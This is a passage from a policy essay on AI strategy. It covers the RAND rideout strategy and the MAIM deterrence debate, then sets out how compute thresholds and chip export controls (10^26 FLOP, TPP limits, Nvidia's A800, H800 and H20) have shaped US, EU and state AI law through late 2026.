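Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also takes its name from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it before retaliating. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against the military uses of AI as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mueller had also worked on RAND's 2025 reply to MAIM. An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes some of the details, including two proposed agencies, one to develop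 countermeasures quickly and one to gather intelligence on foreign AI.

The reviewer finds it contradictory to doubt that anyone could detect the approach of AGI but rely on a new agency to detect dangerous uses of AI. A reasonable answer is that an army adopting a new weapon has to build, test and practise with it, which gives outsiders more to see than a change in a training method does. The reviewer's more serious objection is that if AI rapidly improves itself, a country that survives the transition might only be postponing its defeat.

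The two sides disagree most sharply about whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily hardened project would frighten rivals into acting early. Mazarr thinks hardening would calm them, because it removes the temptation to strike. Each view has a Cold War precedent. Wohlstetter's bomber shelters protected weapons meant for retaliation, and they made both sides safer. McNamara opposed a heavy defence of American cities because the Soviet Union would have felt obliged to overcome it. A protected data centre resembles the bomber shelters if AI adds gradually to a country's strength, but it resembles the city defence, or something worse, if the centre could soon produce a weapon that disarms everyone else. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI would advance once it does its own research, which also determines how much a lead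 in the race is worth.

Resilience has the advantage if nobody can settle that question in advance. If a government hardens its power grid against a rapid breakthrough that never comes, it wastes some money but still has a better grid, whereas bombing a data centre to prevent that breakthrough could start a war by mistake. But the promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would be hardest to keep when it mattered most, and he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

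### Uses of the nuclear comparison

All of these proposals borrow from nuclear strategy, including those that reject MAIM. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups: the first years of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon does one thing, that private companies lead AI development, and that software is hard to detect. They also point out that governments disagree more about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

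Hatz defends the comparison on the grounds that most researchers use it for purposes other than copying nuclear policy. Some borrow its vocabulary to describe rivalry precisely, including where AI differs. Others look to it for warnings. In one of the 43 works, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that nobody should put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will leave time for it at the end. The 1946 proposals for international control also let people discuss ideas about AI that would otherwise sound absurd. None of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be alike.

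The MAIM debate supports the point about vocabulary. Within days, critics could say exactly what the scheme lacked, because deterrence theory had already given them a list of conditions to check. But Hatz's defence is narrower than it seems, because she chose works that use the nuclear comparison and make recommendations from it. Her review shows what the comparison can do for careful authors, but it does not test whether a different one, such as aviation or the chemical industry, would have served them better. Officials also use history differently from scholars, and those in Khong's study kept to their Korean comparison after hearing its faults. Anyone who hears "mutual assured" may assume that MAIM brings the stability of MAD, which its critics dispute.

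### Governments and MAIM

MAIM has become a standard topic among researchers, but it does not appear to have become policy. In early 2026, Mazarr judged that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts, by most accounts, did not see defeat approaching. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence.

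Trump's AI plan of July 2025 points away from MAIM. It calls for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and for government help in protecting companies' models from hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to be cautious about these kinds of protection. The plan also asks the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI projects, which is the lowest step on MAIM's ladder, but governments spied on rivals' technology long before anyone proposed MAIM.

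Some of the means of sabotage are already in place without the doctrine. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and communications networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis. Data centres run on the same power grids. Abecassis asks why, if MAIM describes the world as it is, nobody has seen threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls. Governments may think superintelligence is still distant, may be keeping their sabotage secret, or may not reason as MAIM predicts. MAIM meets at most the first part of the test for a hardened frame, since other bodies use its terms, though mainly to argue against it.

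The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would be useful under MAIM and its alternatives. A large training run can fail because of a software fault, a power cut or a foreign attack, and the engineers may not know which at first. A government that suspected its rival could at least use the channel to ask.

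## Compute thresholds in AI law and export controls

Officials can find out fairly easily how many chips a company has and how long it ran them, while spies may struggle to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Many of the AI rules governments have adopted therefore depend on an amount of computation. A training threshold applies to a model and counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A chip threshold applies to hardware and limits how many operations it can do per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance would then be the car's speed.

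A developer can convert a training run's total operations into chip time and cost. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and 100,000 would take 29 days. Either way, the run uses some 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million.

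### The American order and 10^26

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the first rule to set a training threshold. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, explain how they protected its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hand over the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress also used the 10^20 figure to define the data centres it covered.

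The order didn't explain why it used 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for the threshold and notes that no model on the market had crossed it. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold applied only to future models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, had already given 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold.

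Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had also helped draft the order's reporting requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND acknowledged that its staff had given the administration technical advice, and defended the independence of its work from its funders. Neither account establishes who chose the number, which Anderljung and colleagues had published three months before the order.

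In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the first training threshold after less than fifteen months.

### Europe's 10^25 and the state laws

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, six weeks after Biden's order. The European Commission said this would capture the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American threshold is ten times higher because it sits just above the best models of 2023, while the European one sits just below them, and neither side had measured how dangerous a model becomes at a given size.

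The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

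The European threshold is easier to change than the American ones. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. A covered model would have counted as new if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones and that regulating by size could give the public a "false sense of security". Livermore's analysts had used the same phrase about ignoring clusters of desktop computers. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also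 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm, so a badly placed threshold would do less damage under the new law.

New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three laws together as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

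| Rule | Training threshold | Other conditions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Developer can rebut the presumption | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | 10^26, for exporting weights | Exempted published weights | Withdrawn May 2025 |
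| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Same as California since March 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted |

New York's law originally covered models trained on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation, even if their own training fell below 10^26. It also required a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 in favour of California's wording. The change gave companies a single definition to comply with, but it also removed a remedy for one of the best-known defects of compute thresholds.

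### Chips designed to fit the limit

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule required a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The connection matters nearly as much as the speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, met both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

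Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 in China, a version of the A100 with its chip-to-chip connection cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed. Both complied with the rule and calculated as fast as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department dropped the connection test in October 2023 and gave the remaining measure a name, total processing performance (TPP):

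TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the length in bits of the numbers it works on. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. The A100 does 156 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. If a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its TPP stays the same, whereas its MTOPS rating would have gone up. The limit stayed at 4,800.

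Chipmakers could have avoided this limit alone by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones, which buyers could connect much as universities had once connected desktops. The department therefore added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. The department also controlled intermediate chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

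Nvidia then designed the H20, which does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Both figures are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's but disabled most of its processing capacity.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Connection (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
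|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

The 2023 rule achieved much more than the 2022 one, though the H20 is often described as another evasion. Matching the calculating speed of one H100 would take nearly seven H20s, with the added cost and electricity, whereas a single H800 could match it. But the 2023 rule failed on memory, which TPP leaves out, as MTOPS did. The H20 can read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model.

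Officials noticed this much sooner than their predecessors had. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence because of its memory and connection speeds. It reversed course that summer and agreed to license the chip in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue.

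A January 2026 rule put this into numbers. Chips above the TPP limit of 4,800 still need a licence, but officials now judge applications for China case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is comfortably below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, exceeds the TPP limit at about 40,000. Exporters must also show that they are not leaving American customers short, and shipments to China may not exceed half of American sales of the same chip. Bessent's remark about second-tier chips refers to this arrangement.

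The chip-speed threshold above which Washington normally refuses export licences has risen 4.4-fold in a little over three years. It seems to follow Nvidia's product range, just as the 1990s limits followed the next mass-market server. A policy of keeping as large a lead as possible would not have produced that increase. A speed limit also does not stop chips from reaching China without a licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of any diversion.

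### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to nearly the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. TPP, which had been used to test individual chips, now also limited how much computing power a whole country could buy.

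The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the first time the United States had put that number into an export regulation. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted private models less powerful than the best downloadable one, since there was little point in guarding what foreigners could get elsewhere. This second exemption would therefore expand whenever someone published the weights of a stronger model.

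On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of friendly countries by placing them in the second tier. The department could do this by announcement because it had issued the rule itself, whereas Congress had set the old MTOPS figure by statute.

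### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use tests of the model itself to decide what its developer must do. This case for the threshold is narrower than many critics suppose.

They argue that nothing else does the first job as well. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and a model's error rate, and models with lower error rates tend to be more capable. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. The threshold is hard to evade because a model trained with less compute will usually be weaker.

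The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that they can apply before a model is trained. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, but it can test the model's abilities only once the model exists, and it learns how many people use the model only after release. If a run might produce something dangerous inside the laboratory, a rule triggered by test results starts too late. Under the definition in California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company is a frontier developer as soon as it has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold.

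Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is a crude proxy. The law journal article reports that as OpenAI scaled up GPT-3, early versions were close to useless at arithmetic, and then scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Other abilities have appeared at other sizes. Legislators will not find a point on the curve where models become dangerous, just as McNamara's analysts found no bend in the curve of Soviet deaths. Any round-number threshold is a judgement about how many models regulators can handle.

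Regulators must also decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and never more than about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed about as much compute for that stage as for the main run. The European and Californian rules, which count both, have held up better than the advice. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also make someone who modifies another company's model responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

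### Efficiency, distillation and longer answers

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. This estimate is a few years old, and the true rate could well have changed, so the table also gives a faster and a slower rate. The table starts from the ability that 10^26 operations could produce in October 2023, when Biden signed his order.

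| Compute needed halves every | Compute for the same ability in December 2026 | Date when it fell, or will fall, below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 × 10^24 | June 2025 |
| 9 months | 5.4 × 10^24 | April 2026 |
| 12 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | February 2027 |

At the middle rate, a developer now needs about a nineteenth of the compute to train the sort of model the order was written to cover. That amount is well below the thresholds in the state laws and also below the European one. DeepSeek's V3 is a real example, trained with an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. V3 was the base for R1, the model that surprised officials in Washington.

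Whether better methods defeat a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. If a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, is dangerous whenever it appears, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If the main worry is new dangers, it should stay near the largest models. The compute used to train those models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and better methods add a factor of about 2.5, so their effective compute rises more than tenfold annually and new dangers should appear in them first. Defenders may then have time to prepare before smaller models catch up. Heim and Koessler recognise both pressures and think regulators may need to move the threshold in either direction. I find the second aim more realistic for a compute rule, because a threshold low enough to catch every model with an old dangerous ability would soon cover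 hundreds of harmless ones.

Distillation is harder to answer. A company that has trained a large model, or can query someone else's, can use its outputs to teach a small one at a fraction of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation lists several such shortcuts, including cutting out parts of a large model and storing its weights less precisely. In each case the small model keeps much of the large one's behaviour without using enough compute to fall under the law. If the large model's developer is covered, regulators at least know about the original. They may know nothing if the developer is foreign or if someone has copied the model without permission. New York's deleted provision was aimed at this gap.

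Developers can also make a model perform better by letting it work longer on each question. Models that reason at length before answering use much of their compute after training, and a training threshold doesn't count it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, which is at or above the American threshold. This objection applies much more to training thresholds than to chip thresholds, since long answers need fast chips too. It is also a reason to take the memory figure in the 2026 chip rule seriously.

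### How many models each line catches

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts both totals for the end of 2028. It assumes that the world's AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year, that companies will use 40 per cent of it to train released models at first and 30 per cent later, and that they will divide that share among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

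| Threshold | Released by April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Growth at a steady rate from the April 2025 figures to these medians would put the totals in December 2026 at about 65 and 11. These totals are interpolated, and a precise count is hard to make because leading companies seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, projected faster growth at the top, with roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. This threefold disagreement about the present illustrates how hard it is to measure compute without access to a company's records.

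Kumar and Manning warn that their totals differ from the number of models the law will cover. The European rules won't cover a model sold only in China, but they may cover companies that modify another company's model. Kumar and Manning's data also leave out many models well below the frontier, so their forecast for the 10^25 threshold is probably low.

A regulator could manage 81 models if a dozen companies made them, since most duties, such as publishing a safety plan, fall on the company. The Center for Data Innovation objects that lawmakers wanted exceptional rules for a handful of exceptional systems, and that rules covering 200 models no longer fit that purpose.

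Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The median number of models it covers stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The European law's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is also relative, since it refers to the most advanced models and gives no figure.

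A relative threshold has its own problems. Suppose it is set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the law stops covering most of last year's leading models, although they are as dangerous as before. Companies would also have to know how large their competitors' secret runs were. A regulator could solve this second problem by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing the threshold once a year, but models could still drop out of the law's scope when the threshold rose.

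### The federal bills

Most federal bills written three years after the order still contain the 10^26 threshold, as would be expected if it has become fixed. A bill of autumn 2025 defined an advanced AI system by that figure alone. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress passed a resolution. That would be an even stricter limit on changes than the 180-day wait that Congress attached to computer exports in 1997.

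The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 also kept 10^26. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft added a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers", which the state laws lacked. The clearest case is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

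The bill lets a new official in the Commerce Department raise that figure but not lower it. The official must review it at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". A new figure could not take effect for at least 180 days. The ban on lowering the figure is odd, because improving algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold. Falling chip prices are a reason to raise it, since they bring smaller companies over the line. But a regulator who became convinced that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations were dangerous would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

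The compute threshold matters less in the FRONTIER Act than it first appears, because the heavier duties depend on revenue and spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, sets out two higher tiers, measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones must also submit to assessment by licensed outside organisations. A start-up that spent $140 million on one model of 10^26 operations would fall far short of the first tier. In practice the spending test would mostly determine which developers face the heavier duties. It avoids the problems with distillation, though a company could stay below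 it by training small models cheaply.

Others have argued for a lower threshold. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October set it at 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's objection that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At $14 million a model, his worry about small companies has some basis, at least for any duty that applies without a revenue test. But a lower threshold doesn't by itself make a law stricter. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would give the government less power to act on a dangerous model once it had found one.

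The later bills shift the argument further from the compute threshold. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The bills differ over who tests the models, whether a developer needs approval before release and how soon the powers begin. The comparison doesn't address whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives no compute figure and describes the act as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

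The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious of those inputs. Training compute thresholds have so far only triggered paperwork and tests, but a limit on inputs could cap compute, as SALT capped launchers. Officials would then face the same problem as the SALT negotiators, because a company that cannot use more compute has a strong incentive to improve its algorithms instead.

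The 10^26 threshold clearly meets the first two parts of the three-part test. Several legislatures have adopted it from the order that introduced it, and it is law in three states. Whether it meets the third part is less clear. Legislators adopted the figure again in 2025 and 2026, after researchers had published every objection described above and xAI's Grok 3 had become the first model to cross the threshold, in February 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes "frontier model" as a shifting label that laws have tied to compute. But lawmakers have also responded to the objections by adding revenue tests and counting reinforcement learning, and a threshold used only to decide who files a safety plan can be wrong by a factor of ten without doing much harm. Legislators now use the figure out of habit, but it isn't yet as firmly fixed as assured destruction was in the ABM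 Treaty.

The withdrawn rules support that reading. Biden's order and the diffusion rule both contained 10^26, and a new administration removed them within four months of taking office, without needing a vote. The state laws are harder to undo, and a federal statute that only Congress could loosen would be harder still. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed. If methods keep improving at the rate in the law journal's estimate, the compute needed for any given ability will fall to a quarter of its starting level over those 18 months.
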